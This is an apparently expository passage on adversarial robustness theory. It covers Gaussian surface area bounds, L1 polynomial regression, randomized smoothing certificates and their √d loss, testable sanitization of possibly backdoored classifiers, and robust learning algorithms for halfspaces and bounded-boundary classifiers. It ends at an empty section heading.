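For many classes, a limit on Γ gives a limit on K. For example, enlarging or shrinking a ball gives another ball, so the inputs within r of a ball's boundary form thin layers, each the surface of some ball. Klivans and colleagues prove that every ball has a surface area of at most 1, wherever its centre is. Adding up the layers from r inside the boundary to r outside it gives a boundary volume of at most 2r, so K is at most 2. This argument fails for the dotted classifier because its surface area increases rapidly as the dots grow.

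Lange and colleagues list how K grows for standard classes. The numbers in the table are upper limits that follow either from the formulas above or from applying the layer argument to the surface areas in Klivans and colleagues.

| Classifier | Growth of K | K at most, d = 3,072 | K at most, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | constant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ball | constant | 2 | 2 |
| Intersection or union of m halfspaces | √(log m) | 10 for m = 100 | 10 for m = 100 |
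| Any Boolean function of m halfspaces | m | 80 for m = 100 | 80 for m = 100 |
| Box with sides parallel to the axes | √(log d) | 12 | 14 |
| Convex set | d^(1/4) | 60 | 158 |
| Sign of the product of all coordinates | d | 2,451 | 120,104 |

The first four rows do not depend on d as long as m stays fixed. A Boolean function of m halfspaces computes its label from m yes-or-no answers, one for each halfspace. An adversary must change at least one answer to change the label, so the boundary volume is at most the sum of the m halfspaces' boundary volumes, and K is at most 0.8m.

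An intersection of halfspaces contains the inputs that lie in all m of them. Its surface area grows much more slowly than m. Klivans and colleagues give an argument by Nazarov, which sorts the faces of the intersection by their distance from the origin:

1. A hyperplane at distance √(2 ln m) or more has a surface area of at most 0.4/m, because so few inputs lie that far out in any one direction. Even m such faces together contribute at most 0.4.
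2. Inputs are denser near the origin, but faces there cut each other off because the set is convex. Nazarov proved that the faces within distance h of the origin contribute at most h + 1 in total, however many there are. With h = √(2 ln m), that is √(2 ln m) + 1.

The total is therefore at most √(2 ln m) + 2. For a thousand halfspaces, this bound is 5.7, while adding up the individual surface areas gives a bound of about 400.

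A box is an intersection of 2d halfspaces, so K grows at most like √(log d). For a cube centred at the origin that contains half of all inputs, the boundary volume at r = 0.01 rises only from about 2.7% to about 3.3% when d grows 49 times, from 3,072 to 150,528.

The limit for convex sets is also the best possible, up to a constant factor. Klivans and colleagues describe a set that Nazarov built by intersecting roughly e^(√d) random halfspaces, each with its boundary at distance d^(1/4) from the origin. Its surface area is of order d^(1/4). Convexity alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness at a fixed radius in every dimension, although some convex sets, such as balls, are robust in this sense.

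### Random noise and surface area

A classifier with a small surface area also rarely changes its output under random noise. If the input x and the noise z are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the noisy input is √(1 − σ²)·x + σz. The factor √(1 − σ²) shrinks x just enough to keep the noisy input standard Gaussian.

We can turn x into its noisy version by following cos(t)·x + sin(t)·z as the angle t grows from 0 to θ, where sin θ = σ. At every angle, the moving point is a standard Gaussian input, and its velocity is a standard Gaussian vector independent of its position. Only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the boundary can carry the point across, and that part is a standard normal variable with an average absolute value of about 0.8 in any dimension.

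For a smooth boundary, the point therefore crosses 0.8Γθ times on average. The label at the end can differ from the label at the start only if the point crosses at least once, so

the probability that noise changes the label is at most about 0.8Γσ for small σ.

Since Γ is at most K, this is at most of order Kσ. Klivans and colleagues take the bound from a theorem by Ledoux and Pisier and apply it to general sets. Kane uses the same rotation for polynomials. A polynomial of degree k changes sign at most 2k times around a full circle, so the noise changes its sign with probability at most kθ/π.

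For a halfspace through the origin, the probability that noise changes the label is exactly θ/π. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes 3.2% of the labels, but at d = 3,072, an adversary making changes of the same length could change almost every label.

The bound works in only one direction. A classifier can be very stable under noise and still have a large boundary ratio, because random noise almost never lands in one of the tiny dots described above, while an adversary can always reach one.

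### From noise stability to a polynomial

If a classifier f outputs labels 0 or 1, we can smooth it by averaging its output over the noise. Randomized smoothing uses the same averaging as a defence, but here it is only a step in a proof. The average absolute difference between f and the smoothed function equals the probability that noise changes the label.

The smoothed function is close to a polynomial. Any classifier can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs that begins with 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2 in one dimension. Averaging over noise multiplies the degree-j part by (1 − σ²)^(j/2), so parts of high degree almost vanish. Dropping everything above degree k adds an error of at most (1 − σ²)^((k+1)/2).

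For a halfspace through the origin, noise with σ = 0.156 changes 5% of the labels. Dropping all terms above degree 241 then adds at most 0.05 to the error. So a polynomial of degree 241 differs from the halfspace by at most 0.1 on average, in any dimension.

In general, σ has to be of order ε/Γ to keep the first error below ε. The second error is then small once k is of order Γ²/ε², up to a factor of log(1/ε). A short boundary therefore guarantees a good polynomial approximation whose degree doesn't depend on d.

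### Finding the polynomial by L1 regression

In agnostic learning, the labels need not follow any classifier in the class, and the learner only has to get its error within ε of the best classifier's. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) introduced L1 polynomial regression for this setting. The learner finds the polynomial p of degree k with the smallest average |p(x) − y| on the training examples, which it can do by linear programming. It then chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1 and labels x as 1 when p(x) is at least t.

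The method works for two reasons:

- If the best classifier in the class has error opt, and some polynomial differs from it by at most ε on average, then the average value of |p(x) − y| for that polynomial is at most opt + ε. With enough examples, regression finds a polynomial that is about as good.
- If we choose t at random, the probability of mislabelling an example is at most |p(x) − y|. For instance, if p(x) = 0.8 and y = 1, only thresholds above 0.8 give the wrong label, which is a fifth of them. At least one threshold therefore has an error of at most opt + ε.

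Minimising the average squared difference instead would give a weaker guarantee. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) note in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* that such methods only guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. That bound is of little use when the best classifier makes many errors.

A polynomial of degree k in d variables has up to about d^k coefficients, so the running time is a power of d whose exponent is proportional to k. Klivans and colleagues proved that an exponent of order Γ²/ε⁴ is enough. Pesenti and colleagues reduced it to Γ²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.1, the exponent falls from 10,000Γ² to 100Γ², ignoring constants and logarithms.

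The older proof lost this factor because it measured error by the root-mean-square difference between the polynomial and the classifier, which is never smaller than the average difference. For a halfspace through the origin, the root-mean-square difference falls at best like k^(−1/4), while the average difference for the same polynomial falls like k^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. Pesenti and colleagues avoid this loss by smoothing the classifier first, as in the argument above. They describe their contribution as combining known ingredients.

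Algorithms that use statistical queries can't improve the exponent much, because even for halfspaces they need an exponent of order 1/ε². Klivans and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm and over a wide range of values of Γ, learning all sets with surface area up to Γ to a fixed accuracy requires a number of examples exponential in Γ². This holds even if the labels contain no noise and the learner can query the label of any input.

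For convex sets, Γ² can be of order √d, so the exponent grows with d. The exponent doesn't grow with d for halfspaces, balls and intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces, but the running time is still far beyond practical use at moderate accuracy. With 3,072 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 4 has 3.7 trillion coefficients, and one of degree 241 has more than 10³⁰⁰.

These results depend on knowing the input distribution. Pesenti and colleagues note that efficient agnostic learning is probably impossible for arbitrary distributions, even for halfspaces.

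### Accurate but possibly fragile

Regression is at least nearly as accurate as the best robust classifier, but the classifier it returns, the sign of p(x) − t, may fall outside the class it is compared with and need not be robust. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) point out in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that regression needs polynomials of degree about 1/ε² to learn a halfspace to within ε. These include the product of 1/ε² coordinates, whose sign has a boundary volume that doesn't shrink with ε, even at a radius of ε².

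For ε = 0.1, that is the product of 100 coordinates. At r = 0.01, its boundary volume is 55%, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace. The example doesn't prove that regression would return anything this fragile when a halfspace fits the data well, but nothing in the method prevents it, because regression measures only the average error and not how the classifier behaves near each input. Lange and Vasilyan fixed this for halfspaces by adding robustness constraints to the regression, and Lange and colleagues did the same for all classifiers with a bounded K.

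Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show that a learner can't ignore the boundary volume even if it cares only about robust risk. They compare a classifier's robust risk with the lowest standard error that any classifier could achieve. The difference is the adversarial excess risk. For any classifier and any distribution of inputs in the unit cube, it lies between half of the following sum and the full sum:

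excess error + boundary volume.

The upper limit holds because robust risk is at most standard error plus boundary volume. For the lower limit, the adversary can obtain either label for an input near the boundary, so it can always cause an error there. Without an adversary, the best possible classifier is wrong on that input at most half of the time. Each input near the boundary therefore adds at least 1/2 to the excess, and a slightly more careful count also includes the excess error. This reasoning treats each input separately, so it also works for Gaussian inputs.

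Suppose the lowest possible standard error is 10%, and a classifier has a standard error of 12% and a boundary volume of 6%. Its excess error is 2%, so its excess error and boundary volume add up to 8%, and its robust risk is between 14% and 18%. The simpler bounds only place the robust risk between 12% and 18%. For a classifier with a boundary volume of 55%, such as the product of 100 coordinates, the robust risk is at least 27.5 percentage points above the lowest possible standard error, however accurate the classifier is.

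This term is easier to analyse than the boundary term in the 2019 equality by Zhang, Xing and colleagues because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Zhang, Peng and Yang use it to work out when a classifier should give up some accuracy. Suppose the more likely label inside a narrow stripe of width h differs from the one on either side, and the probability of each label changes at a limited rate across the stripe. Giving the stripe the same label as its surroundings adds excess error of order h², because the stripe is narrow and the two labels are almost equally likely inside it. Giving the stripe its own label adds boundary volume of order r. Using the surrounding label is therefore better when h is below about √r, which is 0.1 for r = 0.01.

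## Making a given classifier robust: where a factor of √d is lost

L1 regression and ordinary training can both return a classifier that is accurate but fragile. Instead of training a new one, we can try to repair it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact ℓ2 radius within which this vote is guaranteed not to change.

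### The certificate

Let f be any classifier, which we call the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x.

Suppose there are two labels, and f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A at every point within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The proof looks for the base classifier that makes g easiest to attack:

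1. An adversary moves x by a perturbation z of ℓ2 length r. The noisy copies now form a Gaussian cloud around x + z instead of x. The label stays the same if f gives label A to more than half of the new cloud.
2. We know only that f gives label A to a fraction p of the old cloud. The worst case is that these are the points whose probability falls most when the cloud moves. At any point, the ratio of the new density to the old depends only on the point's position along z, and it increases in that direction. The worst region is therefore a halfspace with its boundary perpendicular to z.
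3. A halfspace that contains a fraction p of the old cloud has its boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The adversary moves the centre of the cloud r closer to that boundary, so the halfspace contains Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the new cloud. This is more than 1/2 exactly when r is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16 in any dimension. Nobody can prove a larger radius from σ and p alone, because f might be the halfspace in the proof. For a linear f, smoothing changes no labels, and the certified radius is the exact distance from x to the hyperplane.

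Ford and colleagues used the same expression as an upper bound on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the base classifier's nearest error. In the certificate, it is a distance that x can move without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction. The base classifier can still have adversarial examples very close to x, but they are too rare to change the vote.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify many noisy copies of the input and compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability 99.9%. The number of copies limits the radius they can certify. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude only that p is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This limit applies even to a base classifier that gives every input the same label.

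In their 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Predicting a label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. An adversary can also cause abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is almost even.

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier had a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, standard accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. Later methods raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1 from 37% in 2019 to 67% in the comparison that Emmanouilidis and colleagues published in 2026.

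### Noise much longer than the certified radius

The dimension d affects how large σ can be while p stays high, even though d does not appear in the formula σΦ⁻¹(p). Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d. With σ = 0.5 and d = 150,528, this length is 194, which is 167 times the certified radius of 1.16 and about the length of a picture whose pixel values are all near 1/2.

The base classifier has to label most of these distant copies correctly. Ordinary training doesn't prepare it for this, because the noisy copies look very different from the training pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures.

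Suppose we can't retrain f and know only that it gives the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance R of x. To be sure of the vote, we have to keep the noise within that distance, so σ can be at most about R/√d. For R = 1 and d = 3,072, this gives σ = 0.018. With p = 0.99, the certified radius is then about 0.04, although f is constant out to a distance of 1. At d = 150,528, the certified radius is about 0.006.

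This calculation shows how smoothing can lose a factor of √d, but it does not prove that other methods must lose it. Even smoothing would avoid the loss if we knew p exactly, because as σ shrinks, p approaches 1 so quickly that σΦ⁻¹(p) approaches R. But p is then too close to 1 to estimate from samples. To certify half of R at d = 3,072, we would need more than 10¹⁶⁰ noisy copies.

The loss also depends on what f does beyond distance R. In the worst case, f gives one label inside a ball of radius R around x and the other label everywhere else. If the boundary is instead a hyperplane at distance 1 from x, smoothing with σ = 0.43 gives p = 0.99 and certifies the full distance of 1. At d = 3,072, the noise is about 24 times as long as that distance, but nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

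### Repair or reject

A repair method is especially useful when the classifier comes from someone we don't trust. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval classifier from another company. The seller might have planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets an applicant reverse the decision with a small change to the application. Lange and colleagues cite 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that such backdoors can be impossible to detect efficiently. Even an honestly trained classifier can have adversarial examples, and in both cases the decision boundary is too close to too many inputs.

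The bank can't rule this out by testing the classifier on random inputs, because these almost never land in the tiny islands that make a classifier fragile.

Cai, Mamali, Sotiraki, Yu and Zampetakis propose a framework called testable sanitization, in which the algorithm doesn't have to find the islands. It can ask f for the label of any input and draw samples from the data distribution, but it has no other information about that distribution. It must then do one of two things:

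- accept f, and return a classifier g that is robust to small perturbations and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs
- reject f as too risky to use

The algorithm must accept every classifier in some agreed class, such as those with a small boundary volume, because otherwise it could reject everything and be useless. It may also accept a fragile classifier if it can make that classifier robust.

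A simple sketch based on smoothing shows how this could work, though Cai and colleagues may use a different algorithm. We choose σ so that the noise is nearly always shorter than R, then estimate how often the noise changes f's answer on random inputs from the data. If this happens on more than, say, 2% of trials, we reject f. Otherwise, we return the smoothed classifier g.

A classifier with a boundary volume below 2% at radius R passes this test, because noise shorter than R can change the answer only for inputs within R of a different label. For any classifier that passes, the noise has more than a 1 in 4 chance of changing the answer on at most 8% of inputs. On the other 92%, the majority label has probability at least 3/4, so g is constant within σΦ⁻¹(3/4) = 0.67σ of each of these inputs. For R = 1 and d = 3,072, that distance is about 0.012. The repair works for any data distribution,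 but it shrinks the radius by a factor of order √d.

Lange and colleagues report that the method of Cai and colleagues has a similar loss. If f has a small boundary volume at radius R, the method guarantees a small boundary volume for g only at radius R/√d. The factor √d is about 55 at d = 3,072 and about 388 at d = 150,528. Lange and colleagues also report that Cai and colleagues prove this loss unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for any method that must work for every data distribution.

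That second claim is much stronger than the smoothing illustration because it covers every algorithm. But in November 2026, Lange and colleagues still listed the work as a manuscript in preparation. The abstract of a June talk about it, on a workshop page of STOC 2026, a theory of computing conference, doesn't mention √d. The claim therefore rests on their description and needs checking against the full proof.

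According to the abstract, no algorithm can make ε arbitrarily small for the class of all classifiers with a small boundary, and the size of the boundary determines how small ε can be. Similarly, the g in the smoothing sketch can disagree with f on up to 4% of inputs when noise changes the answer on 2% of trials. If the boundary is also smooth, Cai and colleagues can achieve any accuracy ε. Lange and colleagues add that this requires a limit on the robustness radius. The results also cover halfspaces and classifiers that return the sign of a polynomial.

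### Why Gaussian inputs avoid the loss

The smoothing sketch keeps the noise shorter than R because we assume nothing there about where the inputs lie relative to the boundary. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and f has a bounded boundary ratio K, the noise doesn't need to be that short. It changes the label with probability at most of order Kσ in any dimension. This is because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part has size σ rather than σ√d.

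We can therefore use noise that is much longer than the radius we want to guarantee. For a classifier with a smooth boundary and small σ, the calculation is:

1. On average, noise changes the label with probability at most about 0.4Kσ.
2. At most 1.6Kσ of inputs can then have more than a 1 in 4 chance of a changed label.
3. For all other inputs, the majority label has a probability of at least 3/4, which certifies a radius of 0.67σ.

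At radius r = 0.67σ, the boundary volume of the smoothed classifier is therefore at most about 2.4Kr. For K = 2 and r = 0.01, that is less than 5%, whatever the dimension. At d = 3,072, the noise has length about 0.82, or 82 times r.

As in the earlier noise bound, this argument multiplies x by √(1 − σ²) before adding the noise. The certificate still applies because the adversary's perturbation shrinks by the same factor.

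Without that factor, the dimension can matter again. An example is a classifier at d = 150,528 that labels inputs by whether they lie in a ball around the origin containing half of all inputs. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 without shrinking x increases the typical length of an input by 1.9, while input lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all noisy copies therefore land outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier gives almost every input the same label.

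An unknown data distribution could consist of points that each sit at the centre of a small ball with its own label. Under a standard Gaussian, almost no inputs lie near the centre of such a ball. Lange and colleagues can need exponentially many examples for an arbitrary distribution for a similar reason. The inputs could be the strings of an error-correcting code, which are all far apart. Any labelling of these strings can be robust, so an example of one string gives no information about the label of another. A sanitizer has an advantage because it can query f for the label of any string.

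Smoothing still reduces accuracy. In the calculation above, g can disagree with f on a fraction of inputs up to 1.2Kr, which is 2.4% for K = 2 and r = 0.01. A stripe much narrower than the noise disappears completely, because most noisy copies of an input in the stripe land outside it.

Lange and colleagues offer another way to repair a classifier when inputs are Gaussian. We can use the untrusted classifier to label fresh Gaussian inputs, then train a replacement on these examples with their robust learning algorithm. The replacement's boundary volume at radius r is at most a constant times Kr, even if the original was fragile. If the original is close to some classifier with boundary ratio K, the replacement also agrees with the original on most inputs. This limits what a backdoor can do even if no one finds it, but the replacement may still give wrong answers on some inputs that contain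 the trigger.

### Smoothing against ℓ∞ attacks

To certify an ℓ∞ radius with Gaussian smoothing, we divide the ℓ2 radius by √d, which gives σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. For the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 and p = 0.99, σ must be about 0.75 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For the same limit and p at d = 150,528, σ must be 5.2, more than five times the range of a pixel.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work for other norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that noise drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution for each coordinate can't remove the factor of √d for ℓ∞ attacks. The proof uses a base classifier that compares the sum of the coordinates with a threshold. An ℓ∞ attack of size r can move the sum by rd. The noise moves it by only about σ√d, because the noise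 in different coordinates mostly cancels. An attack of order σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote.

For two labels and p = 0.99, this argument shows that no noise of this kind can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d, so another distribution could improve on it by at most a factor of about 3.

Some distributions, such as uniform noise, do much worse. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is spread evenly between −b and b, so the noisy copies fill a cube around x. If an adversary moves every coordinate by s, the fraction of copies that land outside the original cube is 1 − (1 − s/(2b))^d. In high dimensions, this is close to 1 even for small s, and we know nothing about f's labels outside the original cube. Uniform noise therefore loses a factor of √d even for ℓ2 changes. At d = 3,072, no certificate that holds for every base classifier can have an ℓ2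 radius above about 0.06σ, even if all noisy copies get the same label.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the limit to every noise distribution, including those whose coordinates depend on each other. Their proof has three main steps:

1. If the certificate has to hold for every base classifier, an allowed perturbation must not change the distribution of noisy copies too much. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the change and reverse the vote.
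2. The noise must therefore be spread out along each direction in which the adversary can move far. Under an ℓ∞ limit of r, the longest moves have an ℓ2 length of r√d, so the typical size of the noise along these directions must be of order r√d.
3. At least d/2 such directions are perpendicular to each other, so the squared sizes of the noise along them add up. The total squared length of the noise must be of order d × r²d, which averages to r²d per coordinate.

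The variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to d in nearly all coordinates. The theorem gives this growth rate more precisely than the amount of noise. For r = 8/255, d = 150,528 and a vote of at least 3 to 1, it implies a typical noise size of at least 0.61 per coordinate. Gaussian smoothing needs 18, so the theorem does not rule out noise about 30 times smaller.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in high-dimensional images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But this depends on where the extra pixels come from. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture stays recognisable with more noise per pixel than a low-resolution version of it.

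Suppose we enlarge a 32 by 32 picture to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. Averaging the 49 noisy copies divides the standard deviation of the noise by 7, so noise of 5.2 in the large picture does no more harm than noise of 0.75 in the small one. These are the amounts needed to certify the same ℓ∞ radius in the two pictures. In this case, the increase in d does not make certification harder, although noise of 0.75 already hides much of the picture. If the correct label depends on fine detail in the new pixels, averaging removes that detail along with the noise.

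The limits from Kumar et al. and Blum et al. apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier. If we know more about the classifier, we can sometimes certify a larger radius with the same noise. For example, if f uses only m of the d coordinates, changes to the others have no effect, and the certified ℓ∞ radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p)/√m. For m = 100 and d = 3,072, this is 5.5 times the radius for a general classifier.

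A defence against ℓ∞ attacks can also work without smoothing. For inputs made of 1s and −1s, Schmidt and colleagues cancel small ℓ∞ changes by taking the sign of each coordinate.

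## Learning a robust classifier from Gaussian inputs

When inputs are Gaussian, smoothing can repair a classifier without shrinking the radius, provided the classifier already has a bounded boundary ratio K. L1 regression doesn't guarantee that its output has a bounded K, even if a halfspace fits the data best. To get both accuracy and robustness, a learning algorithm has to control robustness during the regression.

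Lange and Vasilyan did this for halfspaces in 2025, and Lange and colleagues did it for every classifier with a bounded boundary ratio in November 2026. In both results, the ℓ2 radius in the guarantee doesn't shrink as d grows. Some earlier robust learners for halfspaces assumed inputs in a ball of radius 1. Lange and Vasilyan point out that rescaling those methods to inputs of length √d makes their running times grow exponentially with √d.

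### Halfspaces

The 2025 algorithm returns a classifier whose standard error exceeds that of the best halfspace by at most order ε and whose boundary volume is of order r + ε. Its running time, d^Õ(1/ε²), is about the same as that of ordinary L1 regression. Here Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to inputs, with a standard deviation equal to a constant multiple of r in every coordinate. It relies on two quantities:

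- noise sensitivity: the probability that the noise changes the classifier's label. We can measure it at one input or average it over all inputs.
- isolation probability: the probability that a random input is isolated, meaning that noise changes its label more than 80% of the time.

The average noise sensitivity of a halfspace is small, of order r. A halfspace also has no isolated inputs, because at least half of the noisy copies of any input stay on the same side of the hyperplane as the input.

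The algorithm has three steps:

1. It finds the polynomial with the smallest average error, as in L1 regression, but considers only polynomials with low noise sensitivity and low isolation. It uses convex versions of these limits, which keep the search efficient.
2. It turns the polynomial into a classifier by comparing its value with a threshold. A single threshold might not keep the error, the noise sensitivity and the isolation low at the same time, so the algorithm uses four thresholds, each in its own part of the input space.
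3. It corrects the result. For each input, it estimates how often noise changes the label, and it reverses the label if the input is isolated.

The correction makes the classifier robust. Suppose that noise changes the label of x less than 10% of the time, and let x′ be an input within distance r of x. If the noise has a standard deviation of at least 2.3r, the noisy copies of x and x′ overlap so much that more than 80% of the copies of x′ also have x's label. If x′ itself has a different label, it is isolated, so the correction gives it x's label. Otherwise, the correction doesn't change its label. After the correction, no change of length up to r can alter the label of x, whatever the dimension.

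Inputs whose labels change under noise at least 10% of the time may stay fragile. Their share is at most ten times the average noise sensitivity. For a halfspace through the origin and noise of 2.3r, this bound is about 7.3r, or 7% of inputs at r = 0.01. The correction changes only the labels of isolated inputs, so it adds little error when few inputs are isolated.

A user can check whether the classifier is robust near a particular input without trusting whoever trained it, because the check relies only on the classifier's known format. If the algorithm did produce the classifier, the check succeeds on all inputs except a fraction of order r + ε. The fully deterministic version of the check depends on the unproven conjecture that randomness doesn't make efficient algorithms more powerful.

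### A band that disappears

The correction can destroy a classifier that is more complex than a halfspace. Lange and colleagues give the example of a thin band between two parallel hyperplanes, with one label inside the band and the other outside. The classifier depends on only two halfspaces, so its boundary ratio is at most 1.6.

Suppose r = 0.1 and the hyperplanes are r/100 apart. The band is 0.001 wide and, if it passes through the origin, contains about 0.04% of inputs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 to copies of an input in the band moves more than 99% of them outside it. Every input in the band is therefore isolated, so the correction erases the band, just as ordinary smoothing erases a narrow stripe.

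This adds an error of 0.04%, which is acceptable for ε = 1% but too large for ε = 0.01%. The first step also fails, because when r is much larger than ε, no classifier within ε of the band has an isolation probability below ε.

A more general algorithm needs noise narrower than r and another way to check whether a point with a different label lies within distance r.

### An extra coordinate for distance

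One direct approach would limit how much a polynomial p can vary near each input. The label of an input x is safe if the threshold doesn't lie in the gap between the smallest and largest values of p within distance r of x. For a random threshold between 0 and 1, the probability of falling in this gap is at most the gap's length, so a small average gap implies a small boundary volume. TRADES, a training method proposed by Zhang, Xing and colleagues in 2019, is a close practical analogue. But finding the largest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

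Limiting the slope of p everywhere is easier, but it makes p inaccurate. A polynomial that approximates a classifier must rise from near 0 to near 1 over a short distance at the boundary. A function with a slope of at most 0.8 takes a distance of at least 1.25 to rise from 0 to 1. A straight ramp of that length differs from a halfspace through the origin by 12% on average.

Lange and colleagues avoid both problems by adding one coordinate, a, which stands for distance to the boundary. Take a classifier f with labels 0 and 1, and define a new function B(x, a):

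- For positive a, B(x, a) is 1 if any input within distance a of x has label 1.
- For negative a, B(x, a) is 1 only if every input within distance |a| of x has label 1.

At a = 0, B equals f. As a increases, the region where B equals 1 spreads outwards. An input x is within distance r of an input with a different label exactly when B(x, r) = 1 and B(x, −r) = 0. The average of B(x, r) − B(x, −r) is therefore the boundary volume of f.

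The training data don't reveal B, because a label shows which side of the boundary an input is on but not how far away the boundary is. However, B has to be consistent with itself. If we move the input by a distance t and also raise a by t, then B can't fall from 1 to 0, because the larger ball around the new input contains the whole ball around the old one. For a smooth function Q(x, a), the corresponding condition is

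‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂ₐQ.

The left side is the steepest rate at which Q changes when we move the input, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The right side is the rate at which Q increases with a. An algorithm can check this condition at random points without any labels.

The learner searches for a polynomial Q in d + 1 variables that satisfies this condition and minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|. It also limits the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) to order Kr. The error and the constraints are convex in Q's coefficients, so standard optimisation methods can solve the problem.

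### Bounding every nearby score

Suppose that Q satisfies the condition everywhere, and let x′ be any input within distance r of x. A short argument then limits the score of x′:

1. Start at the point (x, r) and move in a straight line to (x′, 0). The input moves by at most r, while a falls by r.
2. Moving the input can raise Q no faster than ‖∇ₓQ‖, while lowering a at unit speed reduces Q at rate ∂ₐQ. By the condition, the reduction is at least as large as the rise. Q therefore never increases along the way, so Q(x′, 0) is at most Q(x, r).
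3. Now start at (x, −r) and move to (x′, 0). This time a rises, and Q never decreases. Q(x′, 0) is therefore at least Q(x, −r).

Every point within distance r of x has a score between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), a range that Lange and colleagues call the danger interval. If the threshold is outside this interval, no perturbation of length up to r can change the label. Checking this takes two evaluations of the polynomial instead of a search through a d-dimensional ball.

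For a halfspace through the origin, let s be the projection of x on the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A smooth version of B is Φ((s + a)/0.05), which changes equally fast with s and with a, so it satisfies the condition exactly. With r = 0.1 and a threshold of 1/2:

- An input at s = 0.2 has the danger interval from 0.98 to 1, so its label is safe.
- An input at s = 0.05 has the danger interval from 0.16 to 0.999. This contains the threshold, as it should, because the boundary is only 0.05 away.

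The average length of the danger interval is 8%, almost exactly the halfspace's boundary volume at this radius. The function is also accurate, because it can be as steep at the boundary as accuracy requires. Its maximum slope is 8, ten times that of the ramp above.

### Allowing small violations

Lange and colleagues can't show that an accurate polynomial satisfies the condition at every point, so they allow small violations. The violation at a point is the amount by which ‖∇ₓQ‖ exceeds ∂ₐQ, or zero if it doesn't. They require the average squared violation over random Gaussian points to be tiny.

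An average can't rule out a large violation near a particular input that an adversary might exploit. The algorithm therefore smooths Q by averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and uses the smoothed polynomial P from then on. At any point, the violation of P is at most the average violation of Q over noisy copies of that point.

If two points are close together, their noisy copies overlap. A result called a Harnack inequality uses this overlap to compare the averages at the two points. If the root-mean-square violation around (x, 0) is v, then the violation of P is at most

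v · e^(r²/σ²)

at every (x′, a) with x′ within r of x and a between −r and r. The bound doesn't contain d. As with the certificate for randomized smoothing, only the part of the noise along the line between the two points matters.

For r = 3σ, the exponential factor is e⁹, or about 8,100. To keep the violations of P below 1 around x, the average squared violation there must be below e^(−18), about one in 65 million. If the violations are at most 1, the argument about paths still works when we widen the danger interval by r at each end. The argument can fail for some exceptional inputs, but the algorithm keeps their probability to at most Kr/4.

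### Where the exponent comes from

The learner can succeed only if some accurate polynomial satisfies all of these limits. For any classifier f with boundary ratio at most K, Lange and colleagues construct one from B. They smooth B with noise of size σ, then keep only the terms of degree k or lower. Smoothing preserves the condition, because we can apply the same noise to any two points without increasing the distance between them. The degree k then has to satisfy two requirements:

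- Smoothing changes f by about Kσ on average, so σ can be at most of order ε/K.
- Dropping the terms above degree k adds squared violations of about e^(−σ²k). These must be smaller than about e^(−r²/σ²), so k must be at least of order r²/σ⁴. Even for a very small radius, k must be at least of order 1/σ² to keep the polynomial accurate.

With σ = ε/K, the degree comes to K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The running time is therefore

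d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

In this algorithm, the width of the noise depends on the allowed error ε, while the halfspace algorithm's noise is as wide as r. This solves the problem of the thin band. The smoothing can still erase a band much narrower than ε/K, but such a band contains so few inputs that losing it adds less than ε to the error. When r is much larger than ε, the second term of the exponent comes from using noise much narrower than the radius.

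### Combining three thresholds

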